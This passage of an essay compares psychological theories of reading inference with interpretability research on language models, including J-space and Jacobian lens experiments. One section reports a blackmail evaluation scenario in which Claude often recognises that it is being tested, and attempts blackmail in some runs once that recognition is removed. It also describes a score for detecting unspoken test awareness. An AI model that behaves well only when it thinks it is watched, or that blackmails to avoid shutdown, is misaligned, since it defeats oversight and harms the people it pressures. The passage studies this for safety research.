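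### The trouble with "easily available"

Garnham and Keenan both objected that the minimalist hypothesis becomes circular unless researchers can measure how easily available information is separately from the inference they want to predict. Without such a measure, a minimalist can say that a character's goal must have been easily available if one experiment shows that readers infer it, and that it presumably wasn't if the next experiment finds no such inference. The objection seems right about the general hypothesis, although individual predictions, such as the one about Curtis, were specific enough to fail.

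Garnham argued more broadly, in *Minimalism versus constructionism*, that minimalism and constructionism are a false dichotomy. McKoon and Ratcliff had described constructionists as believing that readers form a complete, lifelike representation of the situation. Garnham replied that nobody could believe this, since there is no end to the detail one could add to a scene. He also argued that readers often can't establish local coherence without thinking about the situation. In an example from Sanford and Moxey, Fred puts a book on a table and then rests his mug on the book, which makes sense. It doesn't make sense if he puts wallpaper on a wall and then rests his mug on the wallpaper, although the sentences have the same form and repeat their nouns in the same way. To notice the problem, a reader has to know that wallpaper on a wall is vertical.

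The example of the actress who falls from the fourteenth storey also doesn't distinguish well between the theories. McKoon and Ratcliff took the weak evidence that readers infer "dead" as support for minimalism. But Glenberg and Mathew pointed out that a mental model of the story would only represent her as falling, somewhere below the fourteenth storey. Constructionists don't have to predict that readers infer her death, and Graesser, Singer and Trabasso generally don't.

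Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*, raised further objections, including one to how minimalists define automaticity. As Clegg explains, McKoon and Ratcliff describe automatic inferences as fast and easy, made within a few hundred milliseconds, yet they also expect readers to restore local coherence when this takes conscious problem-solving, which is neither fast nor easy. They also offer no way to recognise strategic reading other than by the effortful inferences it is supposed to produce.

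### When readers lack the knowledge

Both theories predict that readers will work out a missing reason if a sentence depends on it. In *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, Noordman, Vonk and colleagues report experiments in which people reading short explanatory texts on unfamiliar subjects often did not. One text, about spray cans, said that chlorine compounds make good propellants because they react with almost no other substance. This is a good reason only if a propellant must not react with the product in the can. Some people had just read a sentence stating this, while others would have had to infer it.

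If readers made the inference while reading, they should have taken longer over the "because" sentence when the explicit statement had not come before it. They took 3,921 milliseconds without the statement and 3,807 with it, which was not a significant difference. When later asked whether the statement was true, those who had not read it took 2,955 milliseconds to answer and those who had took 2,657. This difference was significant, which suggests that many people made the inference only when asked.

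A gap of 114 milliseconds might still reflect a small effect, but a second experiment makes the conclusion more believable. The researchers replaced the helpful sentence with its opposite, so the text said propellants must combine with the product. Of the people asked to check the texts for possible improvements, 76% missed the contradiction. Even when the instructions warned of a possible inconsistency, 45% missed it.

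The result changed when readers had a reason to make the inference. When people knew beforehand that they would have to explain how spray cans work, they took 5,411 milliseconds to read the "because" sentence without the explicit statement and 4,700 with it. People given a question about another part of the text showed no such difference. People who had to judge the consistency of every sentence also took about 600 milliseconds longer when the statement was missing. Their later verification times did not differ significantly, which Noordman and colleagues take as a sign that these readers had already made the inference. This evidence is weak, because the difference was 273 milliseconds, nearly as large as the significant difference in the first experiment.

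Results differed for familiar subjects. In a story about a girl looking for a room to rent, the room was large, but she would not be allowed to make music in it. The "but" clause makes sense if she wants to make music. People read the clause in 1,473 milliseconds when the story had already mentioned her wish, and in 1,536 when it had not. This time the difference was significant, and verification times were almost equal. In another comparison, economics experts inferred the causal relations in economic texts even without the word "because", while non-experts did not, although they knew the individual concepts.

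These results are awkward for the minimalist hypothesis, on which readers make whatever inferences local coherence requires. McKoon and Ratcliff could reply that the spray-can sentence was already coherent enough, because readers can see from the word "because" that there is a reason and accept this without working out the connection. But then what counts as "needed for local coherence" depends on how much understanding satisfies the reader. The results are also awkward for the constructionist theory, since the readers apparently weren't searching very hard for an explanation. Its proponents can point out that the theory always allowed for readers' goals and knowledge, and that it was meant to explain how people understand stories.

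### How old information comes back

Later researchers asked less about which kinds of inference readers make and more about what brings the necessary information to mind. In memory-based accounts, each new piece of text acts as a signal to everything in memory, including earlier parts of the text and general knowledge. Through a process called resonance, information becomes active in proportion to how well it matches the signal, even if the reader isn't trying to recall it.

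An experiment by Albrecht and O'Brien shows why this idea was attractive. People read about Mary, who was meeting a friend at a restaurant. In one version she had been a strict vegetarian for ten years, in another she loved junk food, and a third included nothing relevant about her diet. After several sentences of conversation with her friend, Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries. People read about the order more slowly if she was a vegetarian. The order fitted the sentences just before it, so a reader who attended only to local coherence would have had no reason to slow down.

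Myers, O'Brien and colleagues then tested when the information about Mary's diet was available to readers. It was available just after they read it, unavailable just before she ordered the cheeseburger, and available again afterwards. Readers had evidently not kept her diet in mind throughout the conversation, and the cheeseburger reminded them of it. When the researchers changed the middle of the stories so that attention also moved away from the main character, readers still slowed down, but only at the sentence after the inconsistent one.

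Cook and O'Brien (2014) distinguish activating such information from integrating it with the text and from validation, in which the reader checks whether the two fit. In Mary's case, "cheeseburger" would passively reactivate her vegetarianism, the reader would connect the two, and only checking would reveal the conflict. The distinction also helps explain the spray can case. A reader who knows nothing about propellants has no stored knowledge for the sentence to reactivate, and an explicit statement a few lines earlier may become active without the reader checking it carefully.

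Memory-based accounts keep the minimalist emphasis on availability but let information from anywhere in the text become available, so they can explain many of the global connections that constructionists predicted. Noordman and colleagues add that a reader's goal can make some information more active than the text alone would. The explanation could become circular again if researchers inferred resonance only from the slower reading it is meant to explain. One way to avoid this is to test separately whether readers have Mary's diet in mind before and after they read her order.

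### Why a character acts

Research on characters' goals has combined two tasks that differ in difficulty. In one, the reader has to relate an action to a goal already stated in the story, as with Diane's diet. In the other, the story describes only the action, and the reader has to supply a purpose for it. McKoon and Ratcliff's experiments mostly concern stated goals. The most useful evidence on unstated goals comes from Long, Golding and their colleagues.

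In studies published in 1990 and 1992, readers of stories inferred a character's superordinate goal, the larger purpose an action serves, without being asked about it. However, the test word appeared long after the sentence describing the action, so readers could have used that time to think about why the character was doing it. A minimalist would call an inference made that way strategic.

Long and Golding removed most of that time in *Superordinate Goal Inferences* (1993). They showed each word of a story for 200 milliseconds, with 50 milliseconds between words, which is roughly a normal reading speed for students. The test word appeared 50 milliseconds after the last word of the sentence disappeared. Clegg reports that the inference still showed up, but only among people who did well on a comprehension test after the stories.

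This is good evidence that skilled readers can infer why somebody acts while reading at close to normal speed. The inference may have taken longer than 50 milliseconds, because people could also have made it while responding to the test word. The result for weaker readers is harder to interpret because they responded more slowly to all the test words, including those unrelated to goals, and this may have hidden an inference. They may also have understood less because they made fewer inferences, or a third factor, such as reading speed or working memory, may have affected both comprehension and inference.

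Even for skilled readers, the finding probably doesn't extend to every purpose. The spray-can experiments suggest that readers who don't know what an action is usually for may just accept that the character did it. Readers who have inferred one plausible purpose also may not have considered others. For example, they might infer that a character who buys grapefruit is dieting without considering that the character might just like grapefruit.

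### Speed, intention and effort

By the mid-1990s, both sides accepted that readers routinely connect neighbouring sentences, leave most details of a scene unspecified and seldom commit to a specific prediction. Both also agreed that readers' goals and knowledge can change what they infer. The word "automatic" remained a problem because it usually implies that a process is fast, unintended and effortless, and these properties don't always occur together.

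McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, reports pronoun experiments that separate speed from intention. In one text, Mary and John are doing the dishes when Mary accidentally scratches John with a knife, "and then she dropped it on the counter". It seems obvious that "she" is Mary, and previous researchers had assumed that readers always work this out. McKoon tested whether the pronoun made "Mary" easier to recognise than "John". Each word appeared for 250 milliseconds, and the later questions covered many aspects of the texts.

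Neither this experiment nor three others, with 157 people in all, found a significant advantage for the character the pronoun referred to. In this experiment, the average response time to that character's name rose from 656 milliseconds just before the pronoun to 669 shortly after it, while the time for the other character's name fell from 633 to 624. Reading speed alone does not explain the result, since people reading at the same rate did connect "the criminal" with "burglar".

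McKoon then made it easy and worthwhile for readers to identify the right character. Each text was now a single sentence, the question afterwards was always about who had done what, and a five-letter word stayed on the screen for about 533 milliseconds. Under these conditions, the right character did gain an advantage. The advantage disappeared when the longer texts returned, even though the words still appeared slowly and the questions were still about the pronoun, so extra time was not enough. McKoon thinks readers also needed to be able to anticipate the pronoun and the question. She cautions that texts with two equally prominent characters are unusual, and that a pronoun normally refers to somebody who already has the reader's attention.

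Intentional inferences also don't always take more effort than unintentional ones. Haviland and Clark's readers worked out where the warm beer had come from without being asked, but it took them longer. By contrast, readers seem to choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word with no measurable extra effort when the context makes it clear. When Tracey buys a file, they think of a nail file if her fingernails are a mess and a folder if her papers are. McKoon and Ratcliff conceded that some strategic inferences may be almost as easy as minimal ones.

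Clegg suggests distinguishing two meanings of "automatic". An inference can be automatic because readers make it routinely, or because it is fast, unconscious and takes little effort. The delayed reaction to Mary's cheeseburger is automatic only in the first sense, since readers noticed the conflict without being told to look for it, but sometimes not until the following sentence.

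## What "automatic" can mean for a language model

Psychologists judge whether an inference is automatic by how fast readers make it, how much effort it takes and whether they had a special reason to make it. These criteria don't apply directly to a language model. A model doesn't slow down at a difficult sentence, because each token passes through every layer once and takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether it is "the" or a word that changes the meaning of a whole story. A model also always has a task, since it is predicting the next token, and a chatbot usually has a request to answer as well.

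A model's layers give its computation a kind of order. When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, it writes no intermediate steps, but Anthropic's researchers found them in its hidden states. The number 21 reached the top of their readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest that depth in a model could stand in for time in the brain. But depth is a poor measure of effort, since the model runs all its layers however easy the task is.

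### Four candidate definitions

In one sense, an inference is automatic if the model draws it without being asked. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses to Anthropic's research. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves basketball at the word "Jordan", along with other facts such as Chicago, before the text has mentioned sport. This definition is broader than "unprompted", which also requires that the inference be unnecessary for the answer.

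Another option is to count an inference as automatic if the model draws it without chain of thought. This is easy to check, but it includes inferences that a task requires, such as the 21 that Claude worked out on the way to 49. It also excludes inferences that a model may write down without being asked, such as that somebody seems to be testing it. A definition based on whether anyone requested the inference would classify both examples the opposite way.

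A researcher could instead call an inference automatic only if the information is in the hidden state whatever the task is. This definition comes closest to the experiments that give readers different instructions and check whether they still make the inference. The question has to come before the text, since otherwise the hidden states for the text would necessarily be the same in every task. As usual with probing, the information may be present in every task without the model ever using it.

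Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic suggest a fourth meaning in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They found a small part of the hidden state, which they call the J-space, that holds concepts the model is ready to put into words. They propose that processing is automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. To test for this, a researcher has to change the J-space and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

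### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. The lens produced the word lists in two earlier examples, the "WARNING" about a dose of medication and the "soccer" that Claude had silently chosen.

The technique starts from the hidden state at one token and one layer. If a researcher changes one of its numbers slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The researchers computed it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and took the average:

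J = average of ∂(final hidden state at token t′) / ∂(hidden state at token t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Each layer has its own J. Averaging across texts matters because the effects in a single text mix what a concept generally leads the model to say with what is specific to that text. In a question about capitals, a hidden state that represents France might mainly make "Paris" more likely. Other texts use France in other ways, so the average should mostly keep the tendency to produce the word "France" itself.

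To read a hidden state h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which converts a final hidden state into a probability for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning them into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens form a readable list. An older technique, the logit lens, leaves out J and so treats every layer as if it were the last. The two lenses give similar lists in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also reveals recognisable concepts in earlier ones.

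The calculation gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state. The J-space consists of everything one can build by adding up a few of these directions with positive weights. The limit to a few is essential, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has numbers, and an unlimited sum could reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 directions, which is about how many are active at once:

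hidden state = weight₁ × direction₁ + … + weight₂₅ × direction₂₅ + remainder.

The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Its content is readable from just over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, where the lists turn into predictions of the next token.

The same directions allow researchers to swap one concept for another. Suppose the weight of "Spanish" in a hidden state is a and the weight of "French" is b. Exchanging the two weights gives

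new state = old state + (b − a) × Spanish direction + (a − b) × French direction.

If a is 5 and b is 1, the swap removes four units of Spanish and adds four units of French. The rest of the hidden state stays as it was, including everything else the model has computed about the text.

To test whether such a small part of the hidden state matters much, the researchers took a broader representation of each concept, based on the hidden state just before Claude answered a request to talk about it. Only 6–7% of the variation in this representation lay in the J-space. They then used it to repeat the swap of "soccer" for "rugby", along with swaps in categories other than sports. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they instead swapped the remaining 93% or so, scaled to the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials.

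### A language and a line length

To test which tasks depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues used eight prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or decide whether the passage changed language partway through. They then swapped the language for another across the tokens of the question.

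When the researchers swapped Spanish for French, Claude named the language as French. It also changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency before the euro. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Over the eight passages, Claude's answers about the language or facts connected with it followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect on how it continued the passage or whether it noticed a change of language.

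The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks. A researcher who read only the J-space would therefore have seen "Spanish" while Claude continued the passage, and might have concluded that Claude was using it.

The swap covered only the question, so the hidden states for the passage itself, including their J-space part, were still those of a Spanish text. Claude could have drawn on these to continue the passage. The experiment therefore shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" being active at the question, but not that it doesn't depend on the J-space at all. The difference between tasks is still informative, because Claude named the wrong language even though the unaltered passage was just as available to it.

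A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every token. A model continuing a text with short lines has to track their length to break them in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, give the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number.

For one passage, Claude correctly gave the length as 46 and the first letter of that number, spelled out, as F. Number words and digits appeared in the J-space at twenty positions when Claude was asked for the length, and at even more when it was asked for the letter, although that answer contained no number. After the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties, Claude answered 65 and S. When Claude simply continued the text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and it broke the line in about the right place with or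 without the swap. The other passages showed the same pattern.

The swap had no numbers to exchange, so it could hardly have moved the line break, and its failure to do so adds little. The absence of numbers is more interesting because Claude must have had the line length in some form to break the line correctly, and the other two tasks show that the lens can detect such numbers when Claude needs to report or use them.

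### How the question changes what enters the J-space

The line-length experiment suggests that a question can bring information into the J-space that would otherwise stay outside it. The researchers tested this more directly by giving Claude the same passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text that a good prediction would depend on. The passage's tokens were identical, so any difference in their hidden states had to come from the question.

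In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When Claude was asked to predict the word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the J-space at any position in the passage. When Claude was asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions. The results were similar for tense, British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. Claude's predictions fitted the property in every case. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". These are only six examples, but they show that a property can guide the model's prediction without its name appearing in the J-space.

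Another experiment also measured the rest of the hidden state. Claude read JavaScript code after an instruction to imagine that it was written in Python. For this and three similar kinds of instruction, with 24 texts each, the researchers measured how active the name of the imagined property was in the J-space. They also trained a probe for the property itself and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction typically raised the name's activity by several standard deviations but left the probe's reading within about one standard deviation of its normal level. Text that really had the property moved the reading by three to six standard deviations.

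Sometimes the reverse happened. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" ranked low on the lens's list. So the two definitions that refer to the hidden state can give different answers for the same inference. The hidden state encodes the sentence's tense even when the model isn't asked about it, but the word for that tense is mostly absent from the J-space until the model is asked.

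Looking only in the J-space can miss unprompted inferences. If Claude reads that Sharon stepped on glass and "injury" doesn't appear in the J-space, Claude may still have represented the injury elsewhere in the hidden state, where a probe trained on the whole hidden state could find it.

### What a model can do without its J-space

The experiments so far changed one concept at a time. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a shorter or longer range of layers. They spared any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next words, since removing it might only have stopped Claude from giving an answer it had already worked out. They compared the altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the unaltered model and with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

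Even the heaviest removal barely affected five tasks: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Sonnet fell well below Haiku on seven others: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering questions that combine two facts, translating and writing sonnets. The heaviest removal brought accuracy on the two-fact questions close to zero.

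The last two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, with and without chain of thought. The removal hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers attribute this to intermediate results no longer having to stay in the J-space once they are written down. If they are right, chain of thought and the J-space are partly interchangeable, and an inference can need less of the J-space simply because the model wrote down an earlier step.

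At most positions in ordinary text, removing the J-space changed Claude's prediction of the next word much less than it did for the two-fact questions. The researchers describe some exceptions, where the prediction depended on the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, Claude without its J-space produced a plausible continuation that didn't fit the context. These inferences are automatic in the sense that nobody asked for them, but they do depend on the J-space.

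They also recall the difference between local and global coherence, because the text stays fluent from word to word but drifts from its wider subject. A preliminary result points the same way. Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing whether the J-space helps to connect things across a delay, and Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic research, devised a version for Claude. The first word of each sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Removing the J-space made Claude worse at completing the longer sequences but not those where the two words were adjacent. However, the word pairs are arbitrary, so this tests whether Claude can retain a word rather than whether it can work out how two parts of a story fit together.

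### Is independence from the J-space a good definition?

The table shows how the four definitions classify some of these cases.

| Inference | Without a request | Without chain of thought | Whatever the task | Independent of the J-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is Spanish, while continuing it | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the four tasks tested | Apparently |
| The text is Spanish, when naming the language | No | Yes | Yes, in the four tasks tested | No |
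| The line has 46 characters, while continuing the text | Yes | Yes | Probably, but in the J-space only when needed for an answer | Apparently |
| The botanist's nationality, while continuing an article | Yes | Yes | Not tested | No |

The two rows about Spanish point to a problem with the J-space definition. Claude recognises the language in both, and only its use of that information differs. The definition therefore classifies uses of an inference, whereas reading psychologists mostly want to know whether the reader drew it at all.

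The same difficulty is clearer in an experiment on avoiding a word. Claude read a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different country. Across 63 cases, Claude could still name the implied concept after it was removed from the earlier J-space layers, but the removal made Claude fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the concept. Removing a different concept of the same type had a much smaller effect. Claude had apparently inferred the concept in both tasks, but needed it in the early J-space only to avoid naming it.

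Gurnee and colleagues write that their definition only partly matches human automaticity. For example, Claude can do a multiple-choice exam without much of its J-space, though few people would call that task automatic. In a further experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the sum at the start of this section, swapping either 4 or 17 in the J-space had almost no effect, which suggests that the model adds them outside it. The result, 21, then appears in the J-space, and swapping it changes the final answer. Whether the inference "passes through" the J-space therefore depends on whether "inference" means the calculation or its result.

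A deeper mismatch is that the J-space research draws on global workspace theory, which distinguishes information people can report from information they can't, and automatic inferences can fall on either side. On this theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache see the division between Claude's J-space and its other processing as a close parallel. But a reader who works out, without trying, that Joey's brother hit him can easily say so afterwards, so the result of this automatic inference is in the workspace.

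The definition could also become circular. If researchers call a task automatic because the model can still do it without the J-space, they can't then use that result as evidence that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem for the language and line-length tasks, which they chose because the difference between routine and flexible use seemed clear beforehand. But they concede that for most other tasks they can't predict whether the J-space will be involved. The minimalist hypothesis had a similar problem with "easily available" information.

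Psychologists use competition between tasks as a sign of effort, and looking for it in language models could tie the definition more closely to the human idea. When Claude copied out a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the answer reached the top five words in the J-space on 95% of trials. That fell to 72% when Claude also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits. Thinking about two unrelated concepts caused less interference. So some silent work suffers when the model has more to do, even though the computation per token is the same. An inference that nobody requested would be automatic in a sense that psychologists would recognise if a second task like this did not disrupt it.

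### What the lens misses

Any claim that something bypasses the J-space depends on how well the Jacobian lens captures the J-space. The lens has one direction per token, so it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail", for example, shows up as "black". Swapping one country for another changed Claude's answers to questions about countries in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping numbers in the same way worked in none of 48. The researchers can't tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that doesn't match the lens's directions for number words.

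They have also built a version of the lens for about 12,700 common words, including those with several tokens. It shows "blackmail" as a single word, but it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the steps before it.

The lens also returns a list of separate words without the relations between them, which is a serious limitation for inferences about who did what to whom. If "Sharon", "foot" and "cut" all appeared while Claude read about the glass on the beach, this would suggest that Claude had inferred the injury, but the same list would appear if it had represented Sharon cutting somebody else's foot.

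In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness discuss the possibility that the J-space only approximates the model's real workspace, which they call the W-space. The W-space might include a single concept of a sheepdog, or separate concepts for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. An inference that appears to bypass the J-space could then still pass through the W-space.

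Butlin and his co-authors accept that Claude has some representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form a single system. Some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, through separate mechanisms. In that case, "outside the J-space" would not refer to one kind of processing, and the analogy with automatic processing in people would be weaker. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the researchers selected the directions in the J-space for a shared link to future words, and those directions may have little else in common.

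Nanda's team repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They found similar effects for silently chosen words, instructed thoughts and translation, though some were weak. They failed to reproduce the results on rhyme planning and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. The replications he describes don't include the Spanish passages, the line lengths or the fourteen tasks, so the evidence on automaticity comes only from Claude.

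### Recognising a test

When researchers put a model in an invented situation to see how it behaves, the model may infer that it is being tested. This is a good example of an unprompted inference, because the model isn't asked whether the situation is real and can respond without considering it. The inference also matters in practice, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently elsewhere.

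Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. Claude learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to switch it off later that day, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything. Claude attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

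The researchers then removed about thirty directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After this, Claude mentioned a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, typically because it considered blackmail wrong. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, but probably not the main one.

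Nanda cautions that removing the directions in this experiment may mainly have kept Claude from writing certain words. Without the sentence "this is a test" in its reasoning, everything it wrote afterwards could have changed, even if the silent recognition had no effect of its own. He still expects the recognition to have some effect, because Claude also attempted no blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs where it didn't mention a test. At the rate seen after the removal, those runs would have included three or four attempts. This supports his view but doesn't settle the question, because the runs were few and covered only six versions of the scenario.

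Detecting the inference when the model doesn't mention it requires a measurement on the hidden state. The researchers used a simple score, averaged over the J-space layers:

score = average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log probability of 100 unrelated words.

The probabilities come from the Jacobian lens, so a high score means that the hidden state favours words about invented situations. The researchers compared the score with a different method, a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a hidden state into a written description that another model then assesses. In conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and an automated auditor, the autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken recognition of a test. In a pair of one flagged and one unflagged position, the flagged one had the higher score about 85% of the time.

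This is good agreement for such a crude score, but it wouldn't be enough to find rare cases. At this accuracy, a cut-off could pick out roughly three-quarters of the flagged positions along with a quarter of the others. In these conversations, it would select about 150 flagged positions and more than 23,000 unflagged ones. Where the two methods disagree, either could be wrong.

Three other checks mostly gave the expected results. Steering the model towards "test" or "ordinary conversation" moved the score in the right direction on all six sets of tests. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets where the researchers tried it, and the drop was significant on eight. Twelve of sixteen evaluations scored higher than real programming sessions inside Anthropic, and ten scored higher than its staff's ordinary conversations with Claude.

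The last comparison shows how much the score depends on the kind of text. Several evaluations scored no higher than real use, perhaps because Claude didn't recognise them as tests or because the two chosen words didn't capture that recognition. The score could also rise in a real conversation about a novel, where "fictional" would be relevant for another reason. Rewriting the prompts doesn't remove this problem, because it changes the words along with the realism. A lexical baseline would help show how much of the score comes from individual words in the prompt and how much from Claude recognising that the situation was staged.

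## Reading experiments repeated on language models

The simplest way to compare models with human readers is to give both the same stories. In early 2023, Cai and colleagues gave the Sharon story and 23 others like it to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a smaller open model. Each story ended with a question such as "Did she cut her foot?", and the models had to answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". When the story stated the fact, 95% of ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers were "yes". The share fell to 51% when a "yes" required a bridging inference and to 26% when it required an elaborative one. For Vicuna the shares were 79%, 25% and 20%, and the difference between 25% and 20% was not statistically significant.

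ChatGPT's results are in the order one would expect from people, who draw bridging inferences more readily than elaborative ones. But these percentages leave out the "don't know" answers, which made up 42% of ChatGPT's replies and 44% of Vicuna's. "Don't know" is a good answer when Sharon steps on glass and is then looking for her watch. If ChatGPT had answered "don't know" to 60% of the elaborative questions and 40% of the bridging ones, it would have said "yes" to about 10% of all elaborative questions and 31% of all bridging ones. If those "don't know" rates were swapped, the figures would be about 16% and 20%, and most of the difference would disappear.

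The test conditions also differed, with ChatGPT answering dozens of questions in one session and Vicuna starting a new session for each question. In ChatGPT's session, the first few stories gave a good indication of what kind of question would follow. This may partly explain its more human pattern.

Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, removed this difference in a larger comparison. About 20 models and 1,905 people answered questions about the bridging and elaborative versions, and each person saw only one of these stories. For each item, the researchers compared the two sets of answers with the formula

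score = 1 − ½ [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)],

where P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the distribution of the model's answers, and M is the average of the two. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A score of 1, which they report as 100, means that the model and the people gave each answer equally often.

Scores on the inference stories ranged from 39 to 84. GPT-4o scored 62 and GPT-3.5 scored 50, but the first version of a small Mistral model scored highest, and its next two versions scored 49 and 47. Newer models therefore did not reliably answer more like people.

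A low score is hard to interpret because the formula ignores whether a model answers "yes" more or less often than people do. If half of the people answer "yes" to an item, a model that always answers "yes" and a model that always answers "no" both score 69. A low score could therefore come from inferring too much or too little, and the average over all items doesn't show whether a model treats bridging and elaborative inferences differently.

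### When the question supplies the inference

Both studies used a question about whether Sharon had cut her foot, and that question may have prompted the inference. At each word of the question, the model's attention steps can bring in information about the glass and the call for help, and the model can then compute how likely a cut is. It can therefore answer "yes" even if its hidden states contained no information about a cut at the word "help". The question also supplies the idea of a cut foot, which the model would otherwise have had to generate.

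The results would fall in the same order if the model made the inference only when it reached the question. A call for help makes an injury more likely, so the model should still say "yes" more often when asked about the cut in the bridging version. Cai and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT accumulates evidence across sentences, as people do. That may be right, but ChatGPT could instead combine all the evidence when it reads the question.

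Cai and colleagues told the models beforehand that a yes-or-no question would follow the sentences. This instruction may change how a model processes the story from the start, just as an earlier question changed what appeared in Claude's J-space. A researcher who inspected the hidden state at "help" might then be seeing the effect of the instruction as well as the story.

The alternative is to give the model only the story and measure the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This also avoids the problem that probe words cause with human readers, because the model computes the probability of "dead" before the word enters its input. The word therefore can't prompt the inference that its surprisal is used to detect.

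A word's surprisal can't reflect any inference that the word triggers. If a bomb hits the ground and the next sentence begins with "The explosion", the surprisal of "explosion" shows only whether the model had predicted one. Evidence of a bridging inference, which would link the explosion to the bomb, has to come from later words.

### Skipped steps in everyday stories

In *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) used surprisal to test what models know about routine activities. They wrote 21 stories about activities like baking a cake. In one version of the cake story, the baker gets some cake decorations and later adds star-shaped sprinkles. A second version leaves out the decorations, and a third makes clear that there are none. On average, about 74 words separated the two events.

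The researchers timed 251 people, who read three stories each. Participants read about the sprinkles roughly a fifth more slowly when the story had ruled out decorations than when it had mentioned them. Leaving decorations unmentioned made no significant difference, presumably because readers already know that people decorate cakes.

Several of the larger models also gave the sprinkles higher surprisal when the story had ruled out decorations. None of the seven models that did this most consistently gave them significantly lower surprisal when the story did not mention decorations than when it ruled them out, and one small version of GPT-3 showed the reverse. On the cake story, the largest GPT-3 model had an average surprisal of 20.3 when the story mentioned getting decorations, 27.9 when it did not mention them and 28.0 when it ruled them out.

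Hong and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of their knowledge of everyday routines. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the words "cake decorations" make sprinkles more likely even in a sentence that rules decorations out. The version that leaves out the step also leaves out those words, so it doesn't control for their effect.

Surprisal also shouldn't be expected to behave like reading time here because human readers can easily fit in a detail they didn't predict. Sprinkles are only one of many things a baker can put on a cake, so even a model with perfect knowledge of baking should give "star-shaped sprinkles" a lower probability if the story hasn't mentioned decorations. The higher surprisal after a missing step is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge. The lack of a difference between the missing and contradictory versions is stronger evidence, because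 sprinkles should be nearly impossible when the cake has no decorations.

The people also had a cue that the models lacked. After each story, they rated how sure they were that both events had happened, so by the second story they had a reason to keep track of whether events had happened. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may not fail in the same way.

### A test that averaging can pass

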